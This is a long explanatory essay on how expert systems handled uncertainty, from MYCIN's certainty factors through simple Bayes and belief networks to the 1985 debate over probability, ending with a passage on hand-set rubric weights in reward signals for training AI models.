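The difference between simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method is subtler. An example from Heckerman, with the totals worked out, shows where it comes from. Three diseases are equally probable, and each of several findings occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95%, while the odds-likelihood method gives it 57%. Each finding occurs in 60% of patients with the second disease, compared with an average of 50% for the other two, so the odds-likelihood method counts it as support for both the first and second diseases. With still more findings, the probability this method gives the first disease falls towards 50%.

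The expert preferred simple Bayes, though the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.07). The choice of method made no difference to the diagnoses. In 20 of the 24 cases, diseases with the same treatment and outlook accounted for 95% of the probability. Similarly, MYCIN's patients often needed the same drug whichever organism they had.

In five cases the expert preferred the odds-likelihood answers. Heckerman's explanation is that unrecorded overlaps between findings made simple Bayes overconfident, and that the blurring in the odds-likelihood method partly offset this effect. As with Wise's corrected MYCIN, the method with fewer faults did not always perform better. One expert supplied the probabilities, the costs and the ratings, so another expert or another field might have given a different result.

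### The case for rough numbers

Belief networks also worked fairly well with inaccurate probabilities. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities in three networks for liver and bile diseases (*Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, 2013, first written in the 1990s). Even at the mildest setting, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. Over 291,200 runs, the average probability given to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly, although it dropped sharply when the largest errors were added to some kinds of probability.

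One reason is that a lot of evidence pushes the answer close to 0 or 1, where errors in the inputs hardly change it. With every finding available, including biopsy results, the uncorrupted networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978.

The other reason is the scoring. Suppose the correct probability of a disease is 0.7. A program that always answers 0.7 gets the same average score as one that answers 1.0 for half of these patients and 0.4 for the rest, because the errors cancel. But a doctor who treats anyone with a probability above 0.5 would treat all of these patients using the first program and only half using the second. The study's measure can't detect that difference, and Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that it can give a noisy network a better score for departing from the correct probabilities.

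They also generated the test cases from the full network that the three smaller ones came from, so the links between diseases and findings were largely right by design. In keeping with that design, they concluded that builders should worry more about identifying the right diseases, findings and links than about precise probabilities.

Hand-set scores did about as well as probabilities in another large program, QMR. The successor to INTERNIST-1, it covered about 600 diseases and rated the links between diseases and findings on rough scales. In 1991, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared it with a belief-network version on cases from medical teaching materials, in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*. According to Henrion and colleagues, the two performed comparably. The network version left out some of QMR's information, such as the links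 between diseases, so the comparison may understate how well probabilities could do. Still, it gave no evidence that replacing QMR's scores with probabilities would improve diagnosis.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes made a more general case for crude weights. He reviewed studies that compared expert predictions with simple weighted sums. In one, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by fellow students. The table gives the correlation with the actual grades.

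| Method of prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The human judges, on average | 0.33 |
| Random weights with the right signs, on average | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases | 0.57 |
| Best possible weights for these students | 0.69 |

Random weights beat the judges, and equal weights beat weights fitted to data. Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that a wide range of weights produces nearly the same ranking. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in small samples, and they need about 15 or 20 cases per variable to outperform equal weights. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. This is a defence of hand-set weights, and it fits what Clancey and Cooper found in MYCIN.

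But the argument holds only if the variables are the right ones, are on comparable scales, and each shift the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the others. A finding that suggests illness in a child but health in an adult would need a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other. The variables also must not be negatively correlated in a way that makes their weighted contributions offset each other.

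Moreover, correlation mainly measures how well a score ranks cases. Dawes thought this was appropriate because most social choices involve picking the best of a group, such as the applicants for a limited number of places. But a doctor may need to decide whether one patient's risk is above 20%, and a score can rank every patient correctly while still putting some on the wrong side of that threshold.

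### When exact values start to matter

In these studies, imprecise values mostly did little harm. The serious errors came from formulas that could not represent how findings interact, and from numbers that meant something other than what the formula assumed. More evidence tends to correct errors from imprecise values, as it did in Henrion's networks, but it can make the serious errors worse, as in Heckerman's example of the three diseases.

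Values do matter when the total is close to a cutoff or when they are near 0 or 1. Suppose a disease produces some finding in 99% of patients. If the finding is absent, the odds of the disease fall to about a hundredth of what they were. If the true figure is 99.9%, they fall to about a thousandth, so a difference of less than one percentage point changes the resulting odds tenfold. An expert asked for a number between 0 and 1 could easily give either figure.

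Errors that all go in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones. If an expert overrates ten independent findings by 20% each, the combined odds come out about six times too high, whereas random errors of that size would partly cancel. Henrion and colleagues had not tested biased judgements of this kind. They also expected networks that predict events to be more sensitive to errors in their numbers than networks that diagnose causes. MYCIN's treatments were stable partly because some of its drugs each covered several organisms. If every organism had needed its own drug, the nine changed lists on the coarsest scale could have led to up to nine changed treatments.

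The wrong formula can be harmless when effects roughly add up, few rules combine, or the evidence agrees. The EMYCIN systems were right 90% of the time when both readings pointed to the same conclusion. A builder who tested them only on such cases would have had no reason to suspect that they failed on more than two-thirds of the others.

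## How belief networks repaired the faults

A belief network consists of a graph and a set of conditional probability tables. The graph has a node for each uncertain variable, such as whether the alarm sounded, and arrows between some of the nodes. The arrows must not form a cycle, meaning that no path along them leads from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it. A variable without parents has only a prior probability.

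Heckerman and Horvitz read the missing arrows as statements of conditional independence: once the values of a variable's parents are known, only variables further down the arrows can provide more information about it. In the burglar-alarm story, leaving out an arrow from the burglary to Watson's call means that a burglary affects the call only through the alarm. MYCIN's formulas imposed their independence assumptions on every rule, whether or not the rule's author believed them. Someone building a network makes these assumptions one variable at a time and can withdraw one by adding an arrow.

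Heckerman drew such a network for Mr. Holmes, with six yes-or-no variables. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, the alarm has an arrow to each telephone call, and the earthquake has an arrow to the radio newscast. These are all the numbers it needs:

| Variable | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Burglary (b) | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake (e) | 0.0003 |
| Alarm (a) | 0.96 after both, 0.95 after a burglary alone, 0.2 after an earthquake alone, 0.01 after neither |
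| Newscast reports an earthquake (n) | 0.9 if there was one, 0.0002 if not |
| Watson calls (w) | 0.8 if the alarm sounded, 0.4 if not |
| Mrs. Gibbons calls (g) | 0.4 if the alarm sounded, 0.04 if not |

Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations of values. Their probabilities add up to 1, so a full list would need 63 numbers. The network needs only 12, because the probability of any combination is a product of entries from the tables:

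P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) × P(b) × P(a | e, b) × P(n | e) × P(w | a) × P(g | a)

The vertical bar means "given". This product is called the joint distribution, and a program can use it to compute any probability involving the six variables. To find the probability of a burglary given both calls, the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations that include a burglary and both calls, then divides by the total for all combinations that include both calls.

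### The earthquake case, calculated

The sums are short enough to do by hand. If the alarm sounded, the probability of both calls is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and if it didn't, 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. A burglary sets off the alarm with a probability of 0.95. Without a burglary, the probability of an alarm is 0.9997 × 0.01 + 0.0003 × 0.2 = 0.01006. So:

both calls, given a burglary: 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016 = 0.3048

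both calls, given no burglary: 0.01006 × 0.32 + 0.98994 × 0.016 = 0.01906

likelihood ratio: 0.3048 / 0.01906 = 16.0

This raises the probability of a burglary from 0.0001 to 0.0016. The ratio corresponds to a certainty factor (CF) of 0.94, so the two methods agree almost exactly for the original story.

Now the radio reports an earthquake. Earthquakes are so rare that this leaves the probability of one at only 57%:

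0.0003 × 0.9 / (0.0003 × 0.9 + 0.9997 × 0.0002) = 0.5745

But that is enough to make an alarm without a burglary much more likely. Its probability rises from about 0.01 to 0.5745 × 0.2 + 0.4255 × 0.01 = 0.1192. The same calculation with a burglary gives 0.9557, hardly different from before. The probabilities of the calls become:

both calls, given a burglary: 0.9557 × 0.32 + 0.0443 × 0.016 = 0.3065

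both calls, given no burglary: 0.1192 × 0.32 + 0.8808 × 0.016 = 0.0522

likelihood ratio: 0.3065 / 0.0522 = 5.87

The probability of a burglary falls to 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. The calls are now less surprising, because something else could have set off the alarm.

| What Holmes has heard | Probability of the alarm | Probability of a burglary | CF for a burglary, from the network | CF for a burglary, from the rules |
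|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 0.010% | 0 | 0 |
| Both calls | 17% | 0.16% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The newscast | 12% | 0.010% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 0.059% | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The network gets the last two rows right, even though nobody specified that the newscast matters only after a call. Heckerman considers this the most important advantage of belief networks, because the network calculates such indirect relationships and the expert never has to assess them.

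The rules moved the belief in a burglary the wrong way even though their numbers were nearly perfect. Converting the network's probabilities into CFs gives the same figures as Heckerman's rules, except that the rule from earthquake to alarm comes out at 0.96 instead of 0.95.

The network is also easier to revise. When Holmes remembered that it was the first of April, a system with a rule for every combination needed twice as many rules. In the network, the date is one more variable with an arrow to Watson's call. The date needs a prior, and Watson's table grows from two entries to four, so the total rises from 12 numbers to 15. The other tables don't change.

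### Judging effects from causes

The rules in a CF program must go from evidence to hypothesis, which in medicine usually means from effect to cause. Heckerman cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people are usually more comfortable judging from cause to effect. Doctors would rather say how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease.

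Henrion's explanation is that the first figure is a stable property of the disease, while the second also depends on how common the disease is and on what else could cause the symptom. In the newscast example, if earthquakes were ten times as frequent where Holmes lives, the same bulletin would make an earthquake 93% probable instead of 57%, even though the radio station would be just as reliable. An expert who had stated the 57% directly would need to revise it, while one who had stated the 0.9 and the 0.0002 would only have to change the prior.

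Experts can therefore give the probabilities of effects given their causes, and Bayes' theorem then gives the probabilities of causes given their effects, as in the calculation of the 57%. Experts can also draw an arrow from effect to cause where they find that easier. Heckerman notes that Holmes could reverse the arrow between the earthquake and the newscast. That change requires no extra arrows, but arrows from cause to effect tend to keep the graph simpler. If the arrows ran from the alarm to its two causes, Holmes would have to add another between burglary and earthquake, because the two are no longer independent once he knows about the alarm.

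### Getting answers from a large network

Adding up combinations works for the small Mr. Holmes network, but a network with thirty unobserved yes-or-no variables has more than a billion combinations. For years this made exact probability calculations look impractical for large expert systems.

Judea Pearl's method avoids listing the combinations. Each variable receives a message from each neighbour in the graph, summarising the evidence on that neighbour's side. It combines these messages with its own table and passes the result on. In the Holmes network, the calls send the alarm a likelihood ratio of 2 × 10 = 20, and the earthquake sends it a probability of 0.57. The alarm then sends the burglary the ratio of 5.87. Messages from causes enter the calculation differently from those from effects, so news of an earthquake never counts as evidence of a burglary.

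The method gives exact answers when there is only one path between any two variables. Suppose that Watson also telephones when he feels the ground shake. The network then needs an arrow from the earthquake to his call, which adds a second path to the one through the alarm. With two paths, simple message passing could count the same evidence twice. One way to avoid this is to solve the network twice, first assuming that there was an earthquake and then assuming that there wasn't, and average the two answers, weighting each by the probability of its assumption. Suermondt and Cooper (2022), in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, first published in 1990, studied how to choose which variables to fix. The choice matters because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of runs.

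Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988) described another method in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*. They were working on electromyography, the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders from electrical recordings, and wanted to counter the belief that exact methods were not feasible. Their method links any two parents of the same variable, drops the direction of the arrows, and adds links across long loops. The variables then fall into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and the program passes messages between clusters instead of single variables. In the original Holmes network, the largest cluster is burglary, earthquake and alarm, which has eight combinations of values. The amount of computation depends mostly on the largest cluster, so a network with hundreds of variables can be easy to handle if it is sparse, while a much smaller one can be infeasible if every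 variable affects every other.

In 1990 Gregory Cooper, who had helped to test MYCIN with rounded CFs, proved that inference in belief networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knew a method that was fast in every case. One such problem is deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. Anyone can turn the list into a network by making each basic proposition a coin toss, adding a variable for each condition, and adding a final variable that is true only if all the conditions are. The final variable has a probability above zero exactly when the conditions are compatible. A program that could quickly answer every question about every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such list is compatible.

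*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a note from a Princeton research group, cites a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that approximate inference is also NP-hard. Suermondt and Cooper showed that choosing the best variables to fix is NP-hard too, so they offered a quick method that usually finds a small set. These results describe the worst cases, and many useful networks are much easier. Still, the CF formulas had an advantage here, because they ignore how the findings are related and so need only a simple calculation for each rule.

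### The noisy-OR shortcut

Large tables are a problem for the expert as well as the computer. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, the same number that had discouraged MYCIN's builders from using Bayes' theorem.

The usual remedy is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, has some probability of producing the effect by itself, and that the causes succeed or fail independently. The effect is absent only if every cause fails. For two causes with probabilities x and y:

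P(effect) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy

Ten causes now need ten numbers. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, first written in the 1980s, adds one more for all the causes that the author has left out. If the effect occurs with probability p₀ when none of the listed causes is present, and with probabilities x and y when one of them is, the formula for both becomes:

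P(effect) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) / (1 − p₀)

In Heckerman's alarm example, the base rate is 0.01, and the alarm's probability is 0.95 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake. The formula gives 1 − (0.05 × 0.8) / 0.99 = 0.96 for both together, which matches his table.

Henrion tried the method on a network of about thirty variables for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist had estimated the probability that a tree would grow late in the season at 0.1 normally, 0.6 after a warm autumn and 0.8 after late pruning. For a warm autumn and late pruning together, the formula gives 0.91, close to the pathologist's estimate of 0.9. For visible tissue damage, which had four levels of severity and three possible causes, an extended noisy-OR reduced the numbers needed from 54 to 10 and produced similar probabilities. The match was less close for the loss of fine root hairs, where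 one probability was off by 0.15.

The noisy-OR shortcut fails when causes reinforce each other. In the earlier machine example, two high readings together made a malfunction 90% probable, but the noisy-OR predicts only 29% if the readings are treated as causes. A network's author can keep the full table for that variable and use the shortcut elsewhere, a choice that MYCIN's rule writers did not have. The noisy-OR also does not automatically make inference faster. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) points out that a program that expands the few numbers back into the full table still has to process that table. Saving time requires a network that combines the causes one at a time through intermediate variables.

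### MYCIN's formula inside the new method

The noisy-OR formula for two causes is the same as MYCIN's parallel combination formula for two positive CFs. Lucas (2001), in *Certainty-factor-like structures in Bayesian belief networks*, argued from this that researchers had underestimated the older model. He wrote that the noisy-OR and the related noisy-AND "appear to be reinventions" of the functions MYCIN used to combine CFs.

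*Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides based on his paper, works through an example in which influenza causes fever with a strength of 0.8 and a common cold causes it with a strength of 0.3. The patient certainly has a cold and has influenza with a certainty of 0.6. Serial combination gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for influenza, and parallel combination then gives 0.48 + 0.3 − (0.48 × 0.3) = 0.636. A belief network with a noisy-OR gives the same figure if 0.6 is the probability of influenza. In the network, the serial step also requires the assumption that an absent cause contributes nothing. This is often reasonable for a cause, and the base rate can account for whatever remains.

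The match is exact, but the rules in this example run from diseases to a symptom, while MYCIN's mostly ran from findings to an organism. Influenza and a cold can each cause a fever, and x + y − xy is the probability that at least one of them does. A stain and a culture result do not cause the bacteria, so using the formula to combine them requires Heckerman's likelihood ratios and the independence assumptions that go with them. Lucas is right that the arithmetic survived, but here it combines possible causes of a symptom, whereas MYCIN mostly used it to combine evidence for an organism.

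The word "reinventions" also gives MYCIN slightly too much credit. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) traces the noisy-OR to a 1961 paper by I. J. Good, more than a decade before certainty factors, and then to 1970 work by Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee.

Lucas later used such functions on a task close to MYCIN's own. *The Model-based Approach to Computer-aided Medical Decision Support* (Lucas, 2009) describes a network for choosing antibiotics for intensive-care patients who develop pneumonia on a ventilator. One version combined the effects on different bacteria by counting a treatment as adequate if at least one kind was susceptible to it, and another required at least two. For the 19 patients with pseudomonas alone, the first version predicted coverage of 85% to 91% for three antibiotics, and the second predicted 22% to 28%.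 The choice of rule is a designer's judgement, and here it mattered far more than any plausible error in a single probability.

### What still depended on judgement

In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that belief networks overcome "many of the limitations" of certainty factors. This was a considerable concession from Shortliffe, who had invented certainty factors. Some limitations remained, because a belief network still needs numbers, and most of them still came from experts.

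The latest version of Pathfinder had more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) wrote that there is usually no alternative to getting most such figures from experts, since measuring them all would take too much time and money. Henrion's pathologist began with phrases such as "unlikely" or "a toss-up", then converted them into figures, mostly from a fixed list of thirteen values. MYCIN's doctors rated evidence out of ten in a similar way, but a probability has a definite meaning, so anyone with enough records of apple trees could check the pathologist's figures.

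Random errors in such figures often do little harm, as the experiments with noisy networks found, but Henrion describes a case where a small error can matter. The weather records made cold damage in the region 95% probable, but no one had reported any. The pathologist had put the chance of hearing no reports despite real damage at 0.025, which lowers the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 0.1, the probability would have been 67%. The result is this sensitive because two strong pieces of evidence conflict.

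A wrong graph can do more damage. If Holmes forgets the arrow from the earthquake to the alarm, the newscast leaves the probability of a burglary at 0.0016. If he leaves out the alarm and draws arrows from the burglary straight to the calls, the error is tiny with two calls, which multiply the odds of a burglary by 17 instead of 16. But if ten neighbours as reliable as Mrs. Gibbons all telephone, the network without the alarm multiplies the odds by more than two billion. The correct network multiplies them by only about 94, because the calls can do no more than prove that the alarm sounded.

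Drawing the graph at least lets an expert see and question the assumptions. Henrion's pathologist first drew arrows from the records of winter cold to two variables, cold damage in the orchard and reports of cold damage in the region. With that graph, once the program had the weather records, reports of damage on neighbouring farms would not have changed its estimate for the orchard. On reflection, he decided that the two variables were not independent given the records. Further discussion brought out a variable he had left unstated, whether there really was cold damage in the region, and adding it fixed the problem.

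## Why the field changed its mind, and how completely

MYCIN's builders knew about many of the faults in certainty factors (CFs) before outsiders published them. In an internal memo of January 1976, Shortliffe made several of the points that Adams published later that year. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* credits Dana Ludwig, a medical student who had spent a summer studying CFs, with helping on the analysis. Shortliffe also set out five alternative models in the memo, and the one he favoured resembled the method PROSPECTOR's designers were working on at about the same time.

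Clancey cited parts of the memo when he wrote about his umbrella. One passage concerned hypotheses that rule each other out. Under the 1975 definition, a positive CF is never larger than the posterior probability, so the CFs for such hypotheses from one piece of evidence should not total more than 1. Shortliffe noted that MYCIN's rules often exceeded this limit. He also suspected that some rules had conditions that were not independent, but he had not checked them closely.

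The group adopted none of the five models, mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. That February, Buchanan wrote that everyone knew the CF model needed improving, and that a visiting student from France had started the work but would not finish it. Putting other work first was understandable, but MYCIN's good results in infectious disease did not show that the CF model would work elsewhere, and other programs were soon using the same formulas.

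### From one program to many

EMYCIN was a shell, a program that provided the CF formulas and let users supply their own rules. PUFF used it to interpret lung-function tests. SACON used it to advise engineers on structural analysis, but all of SACON's rules had a CF of 1, so it hardly mattered there whether the formulas were sound. IRIS, a separate program at Rutgers University for diagnosing glaucoma, also adopted CFs.

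*Major Lessons from This Work* lists criteria for the kinds of problem that suited EMYCIN. For example, the program should choose from a fixed list of answers, using data collected at one time, and the field should be narrow with a limited vocabulary. None of the criteria covers the features that had protected MYCIN, such as short chains of rules and drugs that each worked against several organisms. But the chapter separately warns that only a few rules should apply at any point.

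MYCIN's builders had also worked around the independence assumptions by hand. They wrote overlapping rules so that the program could still reach a conclusion when one or two test results were missing, but when all the results were available, it could count the same evidence more than once. To limit this, they grouped related findings into single rules and set some CFs as a compromise between patients with complete results and patients with few. They called this solution "not entirely satisfactory". Programmers who started from a shell had the formulas, but they would have had to learn these precautions from the builders or discover them themselves.

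### Why probability was out of favour

Medical programs were already using probability in the 1960s and early 1970s. Some used simple Bayes to diagnose heart disease and acute abdominal pain, and another helped to manage kidney failure. Heckerman and colleagues report that most of them did well in evaluations, and that several were more accurate than experienced doctors. Critics replied that these programs covered small fields, and that false independence assumptions would reduce accuracy more in larger ones. One research group did find that its program's accuracy fell significantly as the number of features grew. Abandoning simple Bayes was therefore reasonable at the time, even though its replacements turned out to depend on similar assumptions.

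The objections to probability were still mostly practical a decade later. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, first presented in 1985, Wise and Henrion (2013) wrote that most researchers on rule-based systems had not found probability very appealing. Wise and Henrion thought practical matters, especially the amount of computation, had decided which method people used. Many researchers also believed the choice made little difference to a program's conclusions, but Wise and Henrion found no experiment that had tested this.

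### The argument of 1985

The first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence met in Los Angeles from 10 to 12 July 1985 (dblp, *1st UAI 1985*). Parsons says in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (1994) that the founders felt other AI researchers were not giving probability a fair hearing. The mainstream view was that probability needed too much computation and data for realistic applications. Judea Pearl spoke at the meeting, and Eric Horvitz recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that people who shared Pearl's outlook seemed to be outside the mainstream of AI.

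*In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) made the most combative case for probability that year. Cheeseman listed certainty factors, fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory among the inventions he called "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He thought they all came from treating a probability as a frequency. Under that definition, a doctor estimating the probability of an infection has to count earlier patients with exactly the same symptoms, and there may be none. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of belief given particular evidence, which anyone can state without a large set of records.

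Cheeseman used dice to answer the complaint that assigning a prior probability implies more knowledge than anyone has. Someone who knows that a die is loaded, but not which number it favours, should give a six a probability of 1/6. That is the same as for a fair die, but this person expects to revise the figure after seeing some throws. He recommended the same approach when nobody knew how findings were related. A program should assume conditional independence, compare its predictions with what happens, and add the missing relationship if the two disagree.

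This answers the complaint about data better than the complaint about independence. A medical program built this way would count overlapping symptoms twice until it had data from enough patients to reveal the mistake, which could take years for a rare disease. Cheeseman's approach at least treats independence as an assumption that evidence can overturn, whereas the CF formulas had no place to record a correction.

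### The rival proposals

Wise and Henrion illustrate uncommitted belief in Dempster-Shafer theory with an example from its developer, Glenn Shafer. Someone asks Fred whether the streets are icy, and Fred says no. Fred speaks carefully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. The theory assigns 0.8 to "not icy" and 0 to "icy". The remaining 0.2 goes to "icy or not icy", because a careless answer gives no information. A probability distribution would have to divide that 0.2 between the two possibilities.

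Shafer presented the theory alongside the Bayesian one in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the 1985 meeting. MYCIN's builders had already written in their 1984 book that it offered several possible advantages over CFs, and that parts of the CF model were special cases of it. They had not put it into the program, and they expected to have to simplify it to make the computation manageable. The theory can assign belief to any set of combinations of answers to a group of questions, so in the worst case it needs far more numbers than a full table of probabilities. Three yes-or-no questions, for example, have 8 combinations of answers but 256 sets of those combinations.

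The simplified versions took little computation but lost much of the theory's appeal. Heckerman and colleagues cite Grosof's proof that the simplified version used in Pathfinder was equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. It therefore made the same independence assumptions as the repaired CFs.

Fuzzy logic dealt with vague words, such as "tall", rather than uncertain events. Some of its supporters thought expert systems needed it because experts use such words all the time. Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, replied that fuzzy methods represented beliefs in the same way as the corresponding probabilistic methods and used similar calculations.

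The Pathfinder group had a more practical reason for rejecting fuzzy logic. One pathologist called a certain kind of cell "rare" if a 4-square-centimetre section of lymph node contained one to five of them, while another allowed up to ten. Fuzzy logic could not have determined which definition a pathologist was using. The group asked four experts to agree on exact definitions, which they did without much difficulty.

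### Pearl's network and Shortliffe's change of position

Pearl's work began with a 1976 paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart, according to Pearl's account, which Nilsson quotes in *Questions and Answers*, an essay on Pearl's career. Rumelhart argued that readers use letters to infer a word and also use the sentence to predict the letters. Pearl noticed that Bayesian reasoning works in both directions too, but that neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR's networks could. He set out to get this behaviour from probability alone, by passing messages along the links of a graph.

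Heckerman traces graphs of this kind to several researchers who developed them independently, starting with Sewall Wright in 1921. In the 1980s, Pearl and others worked out exactly which independence assumptions a graph expresses and how to use them to calculate answers. Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* brought much of this work together in 1988. Horvitz (2011), in *Probability, Causality, and Intelligence*, credits Pearl's research with a critical role in bringing Bayesian statistics into computer science.

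In 1992 Shortliffe and Heckerman argued for replacing certainty factors, Shortliffe's own method, with belief networks. They described belief networks as similar to the CF model but firmly based on probability theory, and as a promising way to build practical expert systems. Shortliffe's change of position was fairly gradual. He had wanted prior probabilities in 1976, and he had helped justify one of MYCIN's rules with decision theory in 1986. By 1992 belief networks had made probability practical enough for him to recommend.

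### What changed people's minds

The proofs that CFs were inconsistent cannot explain the timing by themselves, because Adams published his in 1976 and CFs spread for years afterwards. The people involved mostly credited the proofs and the new methods together, or the methods alone. *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Breese and Henrion, 1988) attributed renewed interest in decision theory to analyses of the older techniques' limits, together with more tractable ways to represent and calculate with probabilities. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) credited advances in representing and computing with networks.

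This fits the original objections to probability. Most researchers had rejected it because it seemed impractical, so a better algorithm gave them a usable alternative to CFs, which a proof that CFs were flawed could not.

Pathfinder's history suggests that experience mattered as well. The project began in 1983 with a program that used plain logical rules and ignored uncertainty. Its builders considered adding CFs, but they gave up on rules because the program worked through them in a fixed order and its expert was tired of answering irrelevant questions. They then tried Dempster-Shafer theory, with probability "low on our list". Next they made the unannounced switch to simple Bayes that so impressed the expert. The result surprised the group and led them to spend the following two years studying how the methods were related. That work included Heckerman's 1985 proof that CFs could be read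 as likelihood ratios.

Cheaper computers probably helped, though this is an inference. Pathfinder's commercial version, Intellipath, ran on ordinary MS-DOS machines. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in 1988, and about 200 pathologists were using it by 1992. Faster hardware alone could not have made the old approach of listing every combination practical, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables. Using the missing arrows in a graph saves far more work than that speedup does.

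Interest in learning from data seems to have come too late to cause the change. Parsons reports strong interest in building networks from data at the 1993 conference, where two of the three prize-winning student papers were on the subject, and says this interest went back a few years. Pathfinder's builders had already moved to probability by then and had taken most of their numbers from an expert. The ability to learn from data better explains why researchers stayed with networks, since a probability estimated from records can replace an expert's guess without any change to the method.

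The commercial history is harder to judge. Maize's *When Artificial Intelligence embraced uncertainty* describes a market for expert systems that grew to billions of dollars before the boom ended in the mid-1980s. Companies failed and AI laboratories closed. Customers who stopped buying rule-based programs also stopped buying CFs, even if they didn't know of Adams's work. Some of the decline in CFs may therefore have had nothing to do with their faults. But CFs survived the bust and were still common in rule-based programs several years later.

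### How far "abandoned" is true

In the year that Shortliffe recommended belief networks, Heckerman and colleagues still called CFs the most popular method for handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages*, described them as widely used and said many commercial shells included versions of CFs or of PROSPECTOR's method. The change happened first among the few researchers who specialised in uncertainty. Their 1993 conference had 151 attendees from 16 countries.

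Parsons, who described himself as a non-probabilist, thought the two sides had made peace by the end of the 1980s and respected each other's views. But from conversations at the conference, he gathered that the supporters of probability thought they had simply won. The programme still had papers on fuzzy methods and Dempster-Shafer theory. Europe had its own conference, which had started in 1986 with the opposite aim. *Information processing and the management of uncertainty* (1995) reports that the European conference's first meeting had a few papers on probability but concentrated on the alternatives.

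Rules also kept one advantage over belief networks, because a rule can apply to any patient or aircraft, while a network describes a fixed set of variables. Wellman and colleagues describe ALTERID, a program that tried to combine the benefits of both. It stored general statements in a form much like rules, with probabilities attached. In one, the probability that a DC-10 engine gives off heavy smoke was 0.75 if it had a bearing fault and 0.01 if it didn't. When a user asked about a particular aircraft, the program assembled a network from the relevant statements. It kept the rule format that had made MYCIN easy to extend and replaced only the arithmetic.

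Certainty factors are still in use. The landslide study mentioned earlier, which used the repaired formula, appeared in 2019. The older practice of asking experts for CFs also survives. In the 2010s and 2020s, university researchers in Indonesia published many small programs that diagnose diseases of people, crops or livestock. An expert supplies a CF for each symptom, and the program combines them with MYCIN's parallel formula.

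## Hand-set weights in the rewards that train AI models

Developers rely on hand-set weights when they train AI models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system gives each answer a single number called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. In most of the experiments below, an answer's reward matters only relative to the average for its prompt. Training makes answers above that average more likely and those below it less likely. The single number has to cover everything the developer wants from an answer, such as accuracy, safety or brevity.

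A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check a piece of medical advice in the same way. For such tasks developers increasingly use a rubric reward, a training signal made by scoring the answer on a list of weighted criteria. A second model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combined the judge's verdicts like this:

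reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable. Some rubrics give mistakes a negative weight. Developers then usually divide by the sum of the positive weights only, so that a faultless answer still scores 1.

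Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions and label every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers chose the weights themselves, setting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but giving it all at once is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150.

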